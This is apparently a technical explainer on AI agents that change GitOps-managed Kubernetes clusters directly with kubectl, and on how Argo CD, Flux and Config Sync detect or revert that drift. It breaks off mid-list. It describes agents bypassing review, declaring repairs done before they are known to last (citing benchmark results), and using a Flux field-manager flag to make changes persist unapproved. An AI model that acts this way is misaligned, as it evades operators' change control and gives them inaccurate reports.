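# When AI agents change GitOps-managed systems directly: configuration drift and conflicts with the controller

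## GitOps, drift and direct changes by agents

In GitOps, a team describes the configuration it wants for a computer system in files, keeps the files in Git (the version control system most programmers use for source code), and runs a program that makes the live system match them. The configuration in the files is the desired state, the system's actual configuration is the live state, and a difference between the two is drift. The *GitOps* entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) glossary defines the practice as continuously evaluating and reconciling one state against the other. Reconciliation is the repeated cycle of comparing and correcting, and the program that does it is the GitOps controller.

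Drift usually starts when someone changes the live system without updating the files. Such changes used to come from an engineer at a command line or from a program with a narrow job. They may now come from an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, often the same command-line tools the engineer uses. If an agent repairs a failing service this way, the repair is missing from the files that the controller works from.

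OpenGitOps, a standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, sets out four principles for such systems. The desired state must be declarative, meaning that it describes a result and not the steps towards it. Its store must keep a complete, unalterable version history. Software must pull the desired state from that store automatically, and must continuously observe the real system and try to apply the desired state to it. (The principles assign these last two jobs to "software agents", which are controllers, not AI agents.) The store need not be Git. Flux, one of the main controllers, can read from a container registry, which Flux's *Core Concepts* calls "Gitless GitOps", although people still mostly edit the configuration in Git.

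### The Kubernetes objects involved

Most GitOps controllers work on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs in containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes stores its configuration as objects, which people and programs all read and change through one component, the API server.

A Pod is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, made up of one container or a few related ones on the same machine. Engineers usually create Pods through a Deployment, an object that holds a Pod template and a replica count, the number of identical Pods that should exist. If the count is three and one Pod fails, Kubernetes starts another.

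According to Kubernetes' *Deployments*, a change to the Pod template triggers a rollout, in which Kubernetes gradually replaces the old Pods with new ones. By default, it keeps at least 75% of the desired number of Pods running during the rollout and never goes above 125%. A change to the replica count only adds or removes Pods.

Many clusters also run an autoscaler, which adjusts the replica count automatically. The one described in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* adds Pods when load rises and removes them when it falls. So even in a cluster without AI agents, something other than the GitOps controller can legitimately change live state without a commit. Kubernetes can record which client owns each field of an object, which helps keep clients from overwriting each other's changes.

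### Imperative and declarative changes

An imperative command is an instruction to perform a specific operation now, such as setting a value or deleting a Pod. A declarative change edits a description of the desired result, and a tool works out the operations needed to produce it.

Three commands of kubectl, the standard command-line client for Kubernetes, come up often. `kubectl patch` sends the API server only the fields to change, and the server updates the object in place, as Kubernetes' *Update API Objects in Place Using kubectl patch* describes. `kubectl edit` opens the live object in a text editor and submits whatever the user saves. `kubectl apply` compares a file describing the object with the live object and writes the differences to the live object.

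The first two make direct changes, meaning changes to live state without a commit. `kubectl apply` is declarative in form, but an engineer or agent who runs it on an uncommitted local file is still making a direct change.

According to the Kubernetes documentation on managing objects, imperative commands take only a single step, but they bypass change review, provide no audit trail, and leave no record of the configuration except what is live. The documentation also warns that managing one object with more than one technique results in "undefined behavior". An agent does this when it patches an object that a controller also manages. "Undefined" is somewhat too strong for this case, though, because the main GitOps controllers have documented responses to direct changes. Those responses vary by controller and setting.

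### The running example

Suppose a company runs a web service as a Deployment called "api". The relevant part of its file in Git looks like this:

```yaml
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: api
spec:
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: api
        resources:
          limits:
            memory: 512Mi
```

The last line is a memory limit. Mi stands for mebibytes and Gi for gibibytes. A gibibyte is 1,024 mebibytes, so 2Gi is four times 512Mi. If a container tries to use more memory than its limit, the Linux kernel may stop one of the processes inside it, which is called an out-of-memory kill. If that was the container's main process and the container is restartable, Kubernetes restarts it, as Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains. A service that needs more than 512Mi can therefore get stuck in a loop of starting, running out of memory and being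 killed.

### The GitOps cycle

The file reaches the cluster, and stays in force there, through a cycle of five steps.

1. Commit. An engineer writes the limit of 512Mi into the file and commits it to the repository, normally after a colleague has reviewed the change.
2. Fetch. The controller, which usually runs inside the cluster, pulls the new version.
3. Compare. The controller builds the complete set of objects that the files describe and checks them against the live ones.
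4. Apply. Where they differ, the controller sends the desired values to the API server. Kubernetes then starts Pods with a limit of 512Mi.
5. Compare again. Some minutes later the controller repeats the check, whether or not anyone has committed anything.

Step 2 distinguishes GitOps from the older arrangement, in which a deployment pipeline outside the cluster pushes changes in. That pipeline needs administrative credentials for the cluster, so an attacker who breaks into it gets the cluster as well, a risk that a freeCodeCamp tutorial stresses. Step 5 matters far more for direct changes, because a controller checks the memory limit again after deployment and a pipeline does not.

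Three controllers recur in the literature. Argo CD is an open-source controller that continuously compares an application's live state with its state in Git and, according to Argo CD's *Overview*, marks the application OutOfSync when they differ. It can then synchronise them automatically or wait for a person to start the synchronisation. Flux is a set of open-source controllers that fetch, build and apply configuration on a timer. Config Sync, the GitOps service that comes with Google's managed Kubernetes, can keep any number of clusters in sync with one source. According to Google Cloud's *Config Sync overview*, that source can be a Git repository, an OCI image (a package in a container registry) or a Helm chart (a bundle of Kubernetes templates).

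How long a cycle takes depends on the tool and its settings. With automatic sync on, Argo CD uses an interval of 120 seconds plus a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so at most three minutes, according to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*. Flux has one timer for checking the repository and another for reconciling the cluster. Flux's concepts documentation gives the second a default of five minutes, but the reference page, *Kustomization*, lists it as a required field, so operators set the interval themselves. That page recommends at least 60 seconds and uses ten minutes in its main example. At each interval, Flux does a dry run against the API server to find what would change if it applied the files, then corrects any drift. It also does this as soon as it detects a new revision in the source.

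### Terraform runs only on demand

Teams often use files to declare infrastructure outside Kubernetes too, including databases, networks, storage and the machines themselves. This practice is called infrastructure as code (IaC), and Terraform is a widely used tool for it. Terraform also compares the declared infrastructure with what actually exists. An engineer runs `terraform plan` to see the differences and `terraform apply` to remove them. But basic Terraform makes this comparison only when a person or a pipeline runs it, so it doesn't detect drift between runs.

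If an agent enlarges a cloud database through the provider's API and the next Terraform run is three weeks away, the database stays enlarged for three weeks. The plan will then probably include shrinking it, and somebody has to work out why. A team can come closer to a controller's behaviour by scheduling frequent runs, but it has to build that itself. Keeping Terraform files in Git is also not yet GitOps in the strict sense, since the last two of the four GitOps principles call for automatic pulling and continuous reconciliation. OpenGitOps' *1.0 announcement* also says that GitOps is more than storing infrastructure as code.

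### Why an agent would change the live system

Now the "api" service starts to fail. Its traffic has grown, its containers run past 512Mi, and they restart every few minutes. An agent on incident duty receives the alert, finds the out-of-memory kills in the Pods' status and concludes, correctly, that the limit is too low. It can fix this with one command:

```
kubectl patch deployment api -p '{"spec":{"template":{"spec":{"containers":[{"name":"api","resources":{"limits":{"memory":"2Gi"}}}]}}}}'
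```

The command has to include the container's name because Kubernetes uses it to find the right entry in the list, according to the examples in Kubernetes' *kubectl patch*. The limit is part of the Pod template, so changing it triggers a rollout. New Pods start with 2Gi, the restarts stop, and the agent closes the incident, but the limit in Git is still 512Mi.

The alternative was to edit the file, open a pull request (a proposed change that a colleague reviews), wait for approval from a reviewer who is asleep at three in the morning, and then wait for the controller to fetch the commit. The patch is quicker and gives the agent immediate feedback: the API server accepts or rejects it, and the agent can watch the rollout in the same session. Agents also commonly diagnose clusters through kubectl, which can change a Deployment as well as read it if the agent's credentials permit. The same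 advantages apply to people. TheServerSide's *Imperative and declarative Kubernetes configuration* recommends imperative commands as fast and convenient for troubleshooting, and human operators also bypass their IaC under pressure.

How often agents do this is harder to establish. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* describes agents that handle rollbacks, Pod restarts and resource scaling during incidents. In the article, Itiel Shwartz, co-founder and chief technology officer of Komodor, which sells such an agent, estimates that it can resolve about 30% of cases alone, with a human informed only afterwards. Shwartz does not specify whether the fixes go straight to the cluster or through a commit. Restarting a Pod normally changes no declared configuration, while scaling often does. Robusta, another vendor in the article, attaches AI-generated documentation to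 pull requests to give human reviewers a starting point, which shows that agents can work through Git when someone sets up a way for them to do so. The claim that agents will tend to make direct changes during incidents is an inference from what is quick and available, and a fairly safe one where an agent has write access and has not been set up to work through Git.

Skipping review can cause problems even when the diagnosis is right. The file for "api" sets a memory limit but no memory request, which is the amount Kubernetes reserves when it chooses a machine for a Pod. If nothing else supplies a default, Kubernetes uses the limit as the request. A patch that quadruples the limit therefore also quadruples the reserved memory, from 1.5Gi to 6Gi across three replicas, and a Pod will not start if no machine has room for it. A reviewer who knew the cluster might have caught this, but the agent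 may find out only when a new Pod fails to start.

### Three possible outcomes

What happens to the 2Gi depends mostly on the controller and its settings.

The controller may revert an agent's direct change. Flux by default reverts changes made with `kubectl edit`, `patch` or `delete`. To prevent this, the Flux documentation says operators can suspend reconciliation or push the change to Git. Argo CD reverts direct changes if its self-heal setting is on, which makes it synchronise when live state differs from Git, even if Git has not changed. If an agent had raised a memory limit from 512Mi to stop Pods restarting, the controller would set it back to 512Mi, Kubernetes would roll the Pods again, and the restarts would resume. The documentation covers direct changes in general, with no separate rule for AI agents, but a patch from an agent is the same API request as a patch from a person, so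 the controller should treat it the same way.

Alternatively, if the agent is still watching or a new alert triggers it, it may find the limit back at 512Mi and raise it again, after which the controller lowers it again. This is a controller fight, a cycle in which two writers keep overwriting each other's value for one field. Because the field is in the Pod template, every round also replaces Pods. The mechanism implies that an agent would behave this way if it responds to the symptom each time and never looks for the cause of the reversal.

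The last possibility is that the change stays. By default, a direct change does not trigger Argo CD's automated sync, so an operator has to turn on self-heal. Introductions to the tool tend to be unclear about this. The freeCodeCamp tutorial describes overwriting manual changes as standard Argo CD behavior, but this happens in the tutorial because its configuration turns self-heal on. Without self-heal, Argo CD reports "api" as OutOfSync and leaves the 2Gi limit in place. The change can also stay because someone has suspended reconciliation or because an ignore rule excludes that field from the controller's comparison. The service works, but the only configuration file anyone would think to read has the wrong limit. Argo CD still attempts one automatic sync for each new commit, so an unrelated edit to the same application can restore the old limit days later.

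## Which live changes a controller treats as drift

Before a GitOps controller can revert the agent's 2Gi limit, it has to recognise the limit as drift. The live Deployment never exactly matches the file in Git. The file for "api" sets only a few fields, while the live object also holds defaults that Kubernetes filled in, status information, and values written by autoscalers and other programs. The controller therefore needs a rule for which differences count as drift. In Flux, the rule depends on server-side apply, a Kubernetes method of applying configuration in which the API server records who owns each field. Argo CD can also use server-side apply, but by default it uses an older method.

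### Field ownership

With server-side apply, a client sends only the fields it manages, and the API server merges them into the existing object. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* calls this partial object a "fully specified intent". For each field, the server also records the field manager, which is the named client that set it. This record is stored in the object's metadata under `managedFields`, which `kubectl get` hides unless the user adds `--show-managed-fields`.

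Each entry in the record has a manager's name, the fields it owns, and an operation, which is "Apply" for server-side apply and "Update" for other writes, including `kubectl patch` and `kubectl edit`. A client must give a name when it uses server-side apply. For other writes the name is optional, and the API server infers a missing one from the User-Agent header, in which programs identify themselves.

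Suppose Flux created "api". Its kustomize-controller, the component that applies Kubernetes files from Git, then owns the memory limit. Without timestamps and unrelated fields, the record looks like this:

```yaml
managedFields:
- manager: kustomize-controller
  operation: Apply
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"api"}:
              f:name: {}
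              f:resources:
                f:limits:
                  f:memory: {}
```

The prefix `f:` marks a field, and `k:` identifies a list entry by its key, here the container's name. The record holds no values, so it shows who owns the memory limit but not what the limit is.

Now the agent runs its patch. When a write changes a field's value, Kubernetes moves ownership to the client that made the change:

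```yaml
managedFields:
- manager: kustomize-controller
  operation: Apply
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"api"}:
              f:name: {}
- manager: kubectl-patch
  operation: Update
  fieldsV1:
    f:spec:
      f:template:
        f:spec:
          f:containers:
            k:{"name":"api"}:
              f:resources:
                f:limits:
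                  f:memory: {}
```

The manager's name identifies the program but not who ran it, so an engineer who ran the same command as an agent would leave the same entry except for the timestamp.

### Conflicts and forcing

A conflict occurs when a client uses server-side apply to change a field that another manager owns. The API server rejects the request with HTTP status 409. According to Kubernetes (2022), the response includes machine-readable details that let the client work out which fields are in dispute and who owns them. The client can then force the change, which overwrites the value and makes the client the sole owner. It can also drop the field from its request, which gives up any claim to it, or copy the live value into its own configuration, after which both managers own the field.

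The agent in the example never sees a conflict because an Update write succeeds even on a field that another manager owns. If it had put the new limit in a file and run `kubectl apply --server-side`, the API server would have rejected the change and identified kustomize-controller as the field's owner. That error is about the clearest hint an agent could get that a GitOps controller manages the field, though the agent could still force the change with `--force-conflicts`.

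Kubernetes strongly recommends that controllers always force conflicts on the objects they manage, because a controller may be unable to resolve a conflict. So the agent's new ownership of the memory limit does not protect the 2Gi value from a controller that follows this advice.

Kluctl, another Kubernetes deployment tool, is more selective and handles conflicts field by field. It forces its own value if the field's other manager is a known manual tool such as kubectl. It leaves other conflicts alone and warns the user about them. An agent that works through kubectl would count as a manual tool under this policy.

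### How a dry run reveals drift

Flux finds drift with a dry run, a request that the API server processes without saving the result.

1. The controller sends the configuration from Git, including the 512Mi limit, as a server-side apply in dry-run mode.
2. The API server merges it into a copy of the live Deployment. 512Mi replaces 2Gi, and fields that the controller neither sent nor owned before stay as they are.
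3. The server returns the merged object, which is a prediction of the Deployment after a real apply.
4. The controller compares the prediction with the live Deployment. The memory limits differ, so "api" has drifted.
5. To correct the drift, the controller sends the request again, this time for real. It regains ownership of the limit, and the `kubectl-patch` entry disappears because that manager no longer owns any field.

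The method doesn't report Kubernetes' default values as drift, because they appear in both the prediction and the live object. But because of step 5, once the controller has corrected the limit, the ownership record no longer shows that `kubectl patch` changed it.

### How each controller compares

Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* describes the default method as a three-way diff between the desired state, the live state, and the last applied configuration, which is stored in an annotation on the object. If a live field is missing from Git but present in the annotation, someone has removed it from Git, and Argo CD should remove it from the cluster. If the field is missing from both, something else set it, and Argo CD leaves it alone. The memory limit is 512Mi in both Git and the annotation but 2Gi in the live object, so the application is OutOfSync.

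Argo CD also has two newer strategies. It switches to structured-merge diff automatically when an operator turns on server-side apply for synchronisation. With server-side diff, it requests a dry run from the API server and compares the predicted object with the live one, much as Flux does. One reason to prefer server-side dry runs, according to an Argo CD design proposal, is that they also run the cluster's admission control checks, which can reject a request before it takes effect. A change that breaks a cluster policy can therefore fail during the comparison instead of partway through a synchronisation.

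An operator can change how Flux's kustomize-controller treats a particular object by adding an annotation to the object's file in Git. Flux has four policies for this:

- Override, the default, makes the object match Git and reverts all changes made with kubectl.
- Merge still overwrites the fields that Git declares, but keeps fields that other tools have added.
- IfNotPresent creates the object if it is missing and otherwise leaves it alone.
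- Ignore skips the object entirely.

Under Override or Merge, the controller would change the agent's 2Gi limit back to 512Mi. Under IfNotPresent or Ignore, the 2Gi limit would stay, and Flux would not report it as drift.

Many teams deploy software with Helm, a package manager that installs applications from sets of templates called charts. A separate Flux component, the helm-controller, manages these releases. Flux's *Helm Releases* describes a `driftDetection` setting that is "disabled" by default. In "warn" mode, the controller does a server-side dry run and emits a Kubernetes event summarizing any differences. In "enabled" mode, it also corrects them. If "api" came from a Helm chart and nobody had changed the setting, the agent's patch would not even produce a warning.

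In version 2.1, Flux offered Helm drift detection only as an experimental feature. Operators had to turn it on for all releases at once, and any drift triggered a full Helm upgrade. Operators can now configure it per release, and Flux patches only the affected objects.

The helm-controller compares the live objects with Helm's stored record, not directly with Git. It first checks that this record matches the desired state and that the controller made the latest release. If an agent changes "api" with `helm upgrade`, it creates a release that the controller did not make, and Flux responds with another upgrade. Because this check is separate from the drift mode, Flux should revert an agent's `helm upgrade` even with drift detection off, but it would not notice a `kubectl patch`.

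Flux 2.8 (2026) made server-side apply the default for new Helm releases. The stated aim was to reduce conflicts and detect drift more accurately, but the announcement includes no measurements. Existing releases keep using the older client-side method until someone opts in, so two releases on the same cluster may use different methods.

Config Sync compares the objects in its source with their live counterparts and also uses server-side apply. It too treats a change to a declared memory limit as drift, and the same reasoning about ownership should apply to fields its source leaves out.

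### Fields that Git does not declare

Suppose the agent notices that its patch has also quadrupled the memory reserved for each Pod, and adds a memory request of 512Mi to bring it back down. Git has never had a value for that field, so the controller has nothing to compare the new value with.

The request stays under the general rule of server-side apply. When a client applies a configuration, the API server removes a field missing from it only if that client owned the field before and no other manager owns it now. The controller never owned the request, so the dry run keeps it, the prediction matches the live object, and the controller finds no drift.

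The controller ignores undeclared fields because it would otherwise try to delete values that other programs are supposed to set. Teams that use an autoscaler, for example, have long left the replica count out of Git so that the autoscaler can change it. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to declare the count and add an ignore rule for it. The drawback of ignoring undeclared fields is that the controller also doesn't check fields that people forgot to declare.

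Flux's kustomize-controller is an exception because its default Override policy also removes undeclared fields that someone added with kubectl. Flux's *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of `kubectl rollout restart`. The command adds an annotation with the current time to the Pod template, which makes Kubernetes replace the Pods. When Flux later removes the annotation, the Pod template changes again and the Pods restart a second time. This matters for agents because restarting a service is one of the first things they are likely to try during an incident.

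Flux documents a way to keep fields added by a live change. If the command includes `--field-manager=flux-client-side-apply`, Flux leaves those fields in place, although it still overwrites anything that Git declares. An agent that has read the Flux documentation could use this flag too, and the flag doesn't show whether someone approved the exception or the agent decided on its own to make its change persist.

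Flux's exception is for kubectl, which not all agents use. An agent that uses a Kubernetes client library, or a tool server built on one, will usually appear in the ownership record under a different name. Given how Flux treats field managers, that agent's memory request would probably survive, while the same request from `kubectl patch` would not.

The choice of command can also affect whether Argo CD's three-way diff shows drift. `kubectl patch` does not update the annotation that holds the last applied configuration, so a request added that way is missing from both the annotation and Git, and Argo CD ignores it. Ordinary `kubectl apply` does update the annotation. If the agent adds the request to a local file and applies that file, the field is in the annotation but not in Git, just as it would be if someone had deleted it from Git. Argo CD should therefore treat it as drift.

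Some lists are exceptions because Kubernetes treats them as atomic, meaning that one manager owns the whole list and any change replaces it. One example is a Pod's tolerations, which allow it to run on machines that would otherwise exclude it. If Git declares two tolerations and an agent adds a third, the agent has changed a declared field, and Flux reverts it even under Merge. The list of containers is not atomic. Kubernetes matches containers by name, so separate managers can own different fields of the same container.

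### Fields last written by kubectl

Field ownership can also hide a field that Git used to declare. Suppose "api" is a Helm release that uses server-side apply, with drift detection in "warn" mode. The agent raises the memory limit to 2Gi, Flux emits an event, and nobody acts on it. `kubectl-patch` now owns the limit. A month later, the team decides to remove the limit and deletes the line from the chart.

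Flux applies the new version without a limit. Because another manager owns the field, the API server keeps the live limit at 2Gi. The next dry run keeps it too, so Flux detects no drift in the limit and the warning stops. The team believes that "api" has no limit, but the container still gets killed if it goes over 2Gi.

In December 2025 the Flux project added an option to the helm-controller for cases like this. The option, `--override-manager`, takes the names of field managers to override during drift detection, and Flux's *Controller Options* gives `kubectl-edit` and `kubectl-patch` as examples. The kustomize-controller has an option of the same name. According to *Kustomize Controller*, in the documentation for Flux Operator, a tool for installing and managing Flux, that option makes the controller take ownership of the other manager's fields and remove any that are missing from the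 source. If the Helm option works the same way, Flux would take ownership of the memory limit and delete it because the chart no longer has one.

An operator has to name each manager, so the option helps only with tools the operator knows about. Listing `kubectl-patch`, for example, doesn't affect changes an agent makes under another name. A Helm release still needs drift detection turned on.

The kustomize-controller takes over another manager's fields only after a successful dry run. If those fields make the merged object invalid, the dry run fails at every reconciliation and the takeover never happens.

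An agent could easily cause this with a reasonable patch, such as one that raises the memory limit to 2Gi and sets a memory request of 1Gi. When Flux tries to restore the 512Mi limit, the merged object has a request of 1Gi and a limit of 512Mi. Kubernetes doesn't allow a request above the limit, so the dry run fails. The agent's fix stays in place, and Flux cannot apply later commits to "api" until someone resolves the mismatch. Flux's documentation does not cover this case, but it follows from the order of operations and the Kubernetes validation rule. Argo CD should get the same rejection when it tries to synchronise.

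For objects stuck in this way, the kustomize-controller has a second option, `--override-manager-before-dry-run`. Flux Operator's guidance is to use it only for recovery and remove it afterwards, because the ownership change remains even if the apply then fails.

### Objects that Git never declared

An agent can also create a new object, such as a ConfigMap (which holds settings for programs) or a second Deployment for testing. The controller goes through the list of objects in Git and looks up each one in the cluster. The new object is not on that list, so the controller does not check it or treat it as drift.

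Pruning in Flux won't delete the agent's ConfigMap, because the controller never applied it. According to Flux, pruning deletes objects that the controller applied earlier and that have since disappeared from the source. Argo CD has an optional setting, orphaned-resource monitoring, which lists objects in a project's namespaces (the named compartments of a cluster) that belong to no application. This can bring the ConfigMap to someone's attention, but it does not delete it.

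Deletion is much easier to detect. If the agent deletes the "api" Deployment, its manifest is still in Git, so the dry run shows that the Deployment would be created again. Flux treats that as drift and recreates it.

### Changes outside Kubernetes objects

GitOps controllers compare Kubernetes objects, so they miss anything an agent changes elsewhere. For example, an agent can use `kubectl exec` to edit a configuration file or clear a cache inside a container without changing the Deployment. If the agent edits the file in only one of the three "api" Pods, that Pod will behave differently from the others until Kubernetes replaces it, but the controller will still report that everything matches Git.

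Changes to data are similar, except that a restart doesn't undo them. If an agent deletes rows from a database, or files from storage that outlives the Pod, restoring the Deployment from Git will not bring them back. The `data` field of a ConfigMap, however, is part of a Kubernetes object, so a controller checks it like any other field if Git declares it.

The table assumes that Argo CD has self-heal on, the kustomize-controller uses its default policy, and Helm drift detection is set to "enabled". Asterisks mark entries inferred from how the controller works.

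| Agent's change | Argo CD, default diff | Flux kustomize-controller | Flux Helm release | Config Sync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared field edited | Notices and reverts | Notices and reverts | Notices and reverts | Notices and reverts* |
| Undeclared field added | Ignores it after `kubectl patch`; notices and removes it after `kubectl apply`* | Removes it if added with kubectl; probably keeps it otherwise* | Keeps it unless `--override-manager` lists the writer* | Keeps it* |
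| New object created | Not drift; orphan monitoring can list it | Does not notice | Does not notice* | Does not notice* |
| Declared object deleted | Notices and recreates* | Notices and recreates | Notices and recreates | Notices and recreates* |
| Command run inside a container | Does not notice* | Does not notice* | Does not notice* | Does not notice* |
| Data changed in a database or on a volume | Does not notice* | Does not notice* | Does not notice* | Does not notice* |

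## How an agent's fix is undone without the agent noticing

Suppose Flux manages "api" under its default policy and reconciles it every ten minutes, most recently at 03:00. The following could then happen to the agent's memory patch. The times are invented, but the order follows from how Kubernetes and Flux work.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:04:00 | The agent sends the patch. The API server accepts it, and kubectl prints `deployment.apps/api patched`. |
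| 03:04:01 | Kubernetes starts a Pod with a 2Gi limit. When that Pod is ready, Kubernetes removes an old one, then does the same for the other two. |
| 03:04:25 | All three Pods have a 2Gi limit. |
| 03:04:30 | The agent reads the Deployment, finds 2Gi and no restarts, and reports that it has fixed the incident. |
| 03:10:00 | Flux finds the drift and sets the limit back to 512Mi. Kubernetes replaces the Pods again. |
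| 03:14:00 | Memory use passes 512Mi, and the out-of-memory kills start again. |

The agent's report was accurate when it made it and wrong less than six minutes later.

### Why the agent gets no warning

The API server's response covers only the agent's own request. Kubernetes doesn't notify a client when another client later overwrites its value. A client can open a watch, a connection that streams changes to an object as they happen, but an agent that runs one command at a time usually doesn't have one open. The agent's session may also have ended by 03:10, and the next alert may start a new session with no memory of the patch.

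The agent also has little reason to look where the reversal is recorded. In the example in Flux's documentation, events for applied objects appear under the Kustomization, the Flux object that tells the controller what to apply. The Deployment's own events would show Kubernetes scaling one set of Pods up and another down, as in any rollout.

### How quickly each controller reverts a change

Argo CD has two delays that are easy to confuse. It checks the Git repository every two to three minutes, according to its *FAQ*, while its self-heal timeout is 5 seconds by default. The self-heal timeout applies to an agent's patch, so with self-heal on, the patch lasts seconds, not minutes. pando85's *ArgoCD GitOps Workflow*, a set of notes on running one person's clusters, lists the belief that Argo CD polls slowly as a common mistake. According to the notes, Argo CD watches the live objects and reacts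 within seconds, and sometimes a manual change never takes effect.

Flux's kustomize-controller reconciles on a timer, so the delay before it reverts an agent's patch depends on when in the interval the agent applies it. With the ten-minute interval in Flux's example, the delay can be anything from almost nothing to ten minutes. Reversals tend to come sooner in a busy repository, because new commits also trigger reconciliation.

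Config Sync watches the objects it manages and reverts any drift it detects. Google Cloud's *Prevent config drift* describes these reversals as quick but gives no figure. Config Sync also syncs again an hour after the last successful sync, even if nothing in the source has changed. If the watch misses the agent's patch, this repeat sync should catch it within about an hour. Operators can't turn off either mechanism.

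### How long an agent would have to wait

For a controller on a timer, the chance that a check misses the reversal is easy to calculate. Let T be the time between reconciliations and v the time from the patch to the agent's check. Assume that T is constant, that the patch lands at a random moment in the cycle, that every reconciliation restores 512Mi at once, and that no commit triggers an extra one. The time from the patch to the next reconciliation is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and T. The check still finds 2Gi if that time is longer than v, so:

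P(check finds 2Gi) = (T − v) / T, for v up to T

| Time of check (v) | T = 10 minutes | T = 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 99% | 92% |
| 30 seconds | 95% | 50% |
| 2.5 minutes | 75% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 0% |

If the controller reconciles every ten minutes, a check 30 seconds after the patch finds it still in place 95% of the time, even though the controller is certain to remove it. Ten checks in those 30 seconds are no better than one at the end, because a reversed limit stays reversed and only the time of the last check matters.

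To catch the reversal with probability p, the agent has to wait pT, or 9.5 minutes for 95%. To be sure of catching it, the agent has to wait the longest possible interval, including any random delay, plus the time the controller takes to run. Flux's example allows one minute for operations such as building and applying, so a safe wait there would be about 11 minutes. If the limit is still 2Gi after that, the change has survived one reconciliation, though a later commit could remove it.

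That wait is long enough only if the agent checks the limit itself. If it checks for restarts, it must also allow time for the fault to return. Suppose the containers run out of memory four minutes after a reversal. An agent that checked for restarts ten minutes after the patch would find a healthy service whenever the reversal came in the last four minutes, which is 40% of the time. The agent would need to wait about 15 minutes to be safe.

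Agents in published tests wait much less than this. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 repair tasks in applications running on Kubernetes. In trials where the agent had made every change in the reference solution, agents that passed declared the repair complete a median of 2.5 minutes after their last correct change, and agents that failed did so after a median of 3.7 minutes. If Flux reconciled every ten minutes, a check at those times would find the patch still in place 75% and 63% of the time, respectively.

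Telling agents to take longer could backfire, though. In the same trials, agents that declared within two minutes passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% of those that took ten minutes or more. Harder tasks do not seem to explain the whole difference, because agents that declared quickly also did better on eleven of the twelve tasks where Fu and colleagues could make the comparison. Many agents made further changes after the correct repair, and they passed less often (53%) than agents that left it alone (70%). So the agent should change nothing while it waits. Scheduling a check of the memory limit 11 minutes later, in a new session if necessary, would be safer than having the agent keep working on the cluster until then.

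### How a reversal can mislead the diagnosis

The formula doesn't apply to Argo CD's self-heal, because Argo CD responds to the patch itself and the delay hardly depends on when the patch is applied. If Argo CD reverts the patch after about five seconds, a check at 30 seconds would almost always find the limit back at 512Mi. The agent is then less likely to report success falsely if it rereads the limit, but more likely to misdiagnose the fault.

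Five seconds may be too short for even the first 2Gi Pod to become ready. Kubernetes would then remove that Pod and keep the three old ones, which would continue to run out of memory. An agent that looks only at Pod restarts and logs would see that its patch succeeded but the fault remained. It may conclude that memory wasn't the problem and change something else, such as the database settings.

Another common check, `kubectl rollout status`, can make this worse by reporting a successful rollout of the old configuration. It follows the latest rollout, which is now the one that restored 512Mi. With the `--revision` option, it follows a specific rollout and fails if another replaces it.

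An agent can also combine readings from before and after the reversal. Suppose it reads the Deployment two seconds after the patch and finds 2Gi, then sees an out-of-memory kill a minute later. It could reasonably conclude that 2Gi is not enough and raise the limit to 4Gi or report a memory leak. But the killed container had a limit of 512Mi. The agent can avoid this mistake by reading the limit from the failed Pod instead of relying on its earlier reading of the Deployment.

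pando85 warns about the same error, in which someone applies a change and then interprets results that come from the reverted state. The notes say that "the user" may authorise exceptions during an incident, so they were probably written for an AI assistant. They don't describe a particular case in which an agent made the error.

There is better evidence that agents revise a diagnosis when a fault persists. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in live Kubernetes systems, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Agents often recovered from a wrong diagnosis by noticing that the failure continued and trying another explanation. In runs without unrelated disturbances, one agent, Stratus, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. This habit helps when the fault continues because the diagnosis was wrong, but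 it leads the agent away from the right answer when a controller has removed a correct fix.

### What agent benchmarks have tested

No published benchmark or agent trace appears to include a GitOps controller that reverts the agent's fix. The claim that a controller can undo an agent's fix without the agent noticing is therefore an inference from how the controllers work and how agents behave in other tests.

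The most relevant results come from Fu and colleagues, who checked whether repairs lasted. They ran 3,000 trials, of which 1,948 failed. In 782 of the failures, the change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or a repeat of the fault. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its required limits. (A failure can count in both groups.) A GitOps controller did not cause the failures in either group, but the results show that agents often stop before they know whether a repair will last.

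Clark and colleagues' test systems use Kubernetes operators, programs that manage an application by reconciling its objects with a description stored in the cluster. An operator can overwrite an agent's patch much as a GitOps controller can. The published success rates don't separate out cases where this happened.

Many benchmarks would miss a reversal even if their clusters had a controller. Fu and colleagues compared six other benchmarks on live systems and found that only one, InfraBench, tests a repair again after a wait or restart. Their own benchmark monitors the system for three minutes after the agent finishes. If an agent declared success 2.5 minutes after its patch, monitoring would end at 5.5 minutes, and Flux running at a ten-minute interval would not yet have reversed the patch 45% of the time. A benchmark for this problem would have to monitor the system for at least one full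 interval.

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticises the accuracy figures reported for AI operations tools because they typically come from production use, with no comparison against the same system without the language model. If a vendor counts an incident as solved when the agent closes it, a fix that a controller later reverts still counts as a success.

### Signs that a controller manages the object

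An agent can find most of the signs before it patches anything. The agents in SREGym ran about 19 to 28 read commands before their first repair, and Deployments were among the objects they read most. An agent that runs `kubectl get deployment api -o yaml` may already have the first of these signs in its output:

- **Labels and annotations.** Flux puts labels containing "fluxcd" on the objects it manages. Argo CD can set the label `app.kubernetes.io/instance` and use it to work out which objects belong to an application. Other tools set that label too, so it is weak evidence. The annotation `argocd.argoproj.io/tracking-id` is more specific, and in an example from derio-net's *argocd drift detective* its value begins with the application's name.
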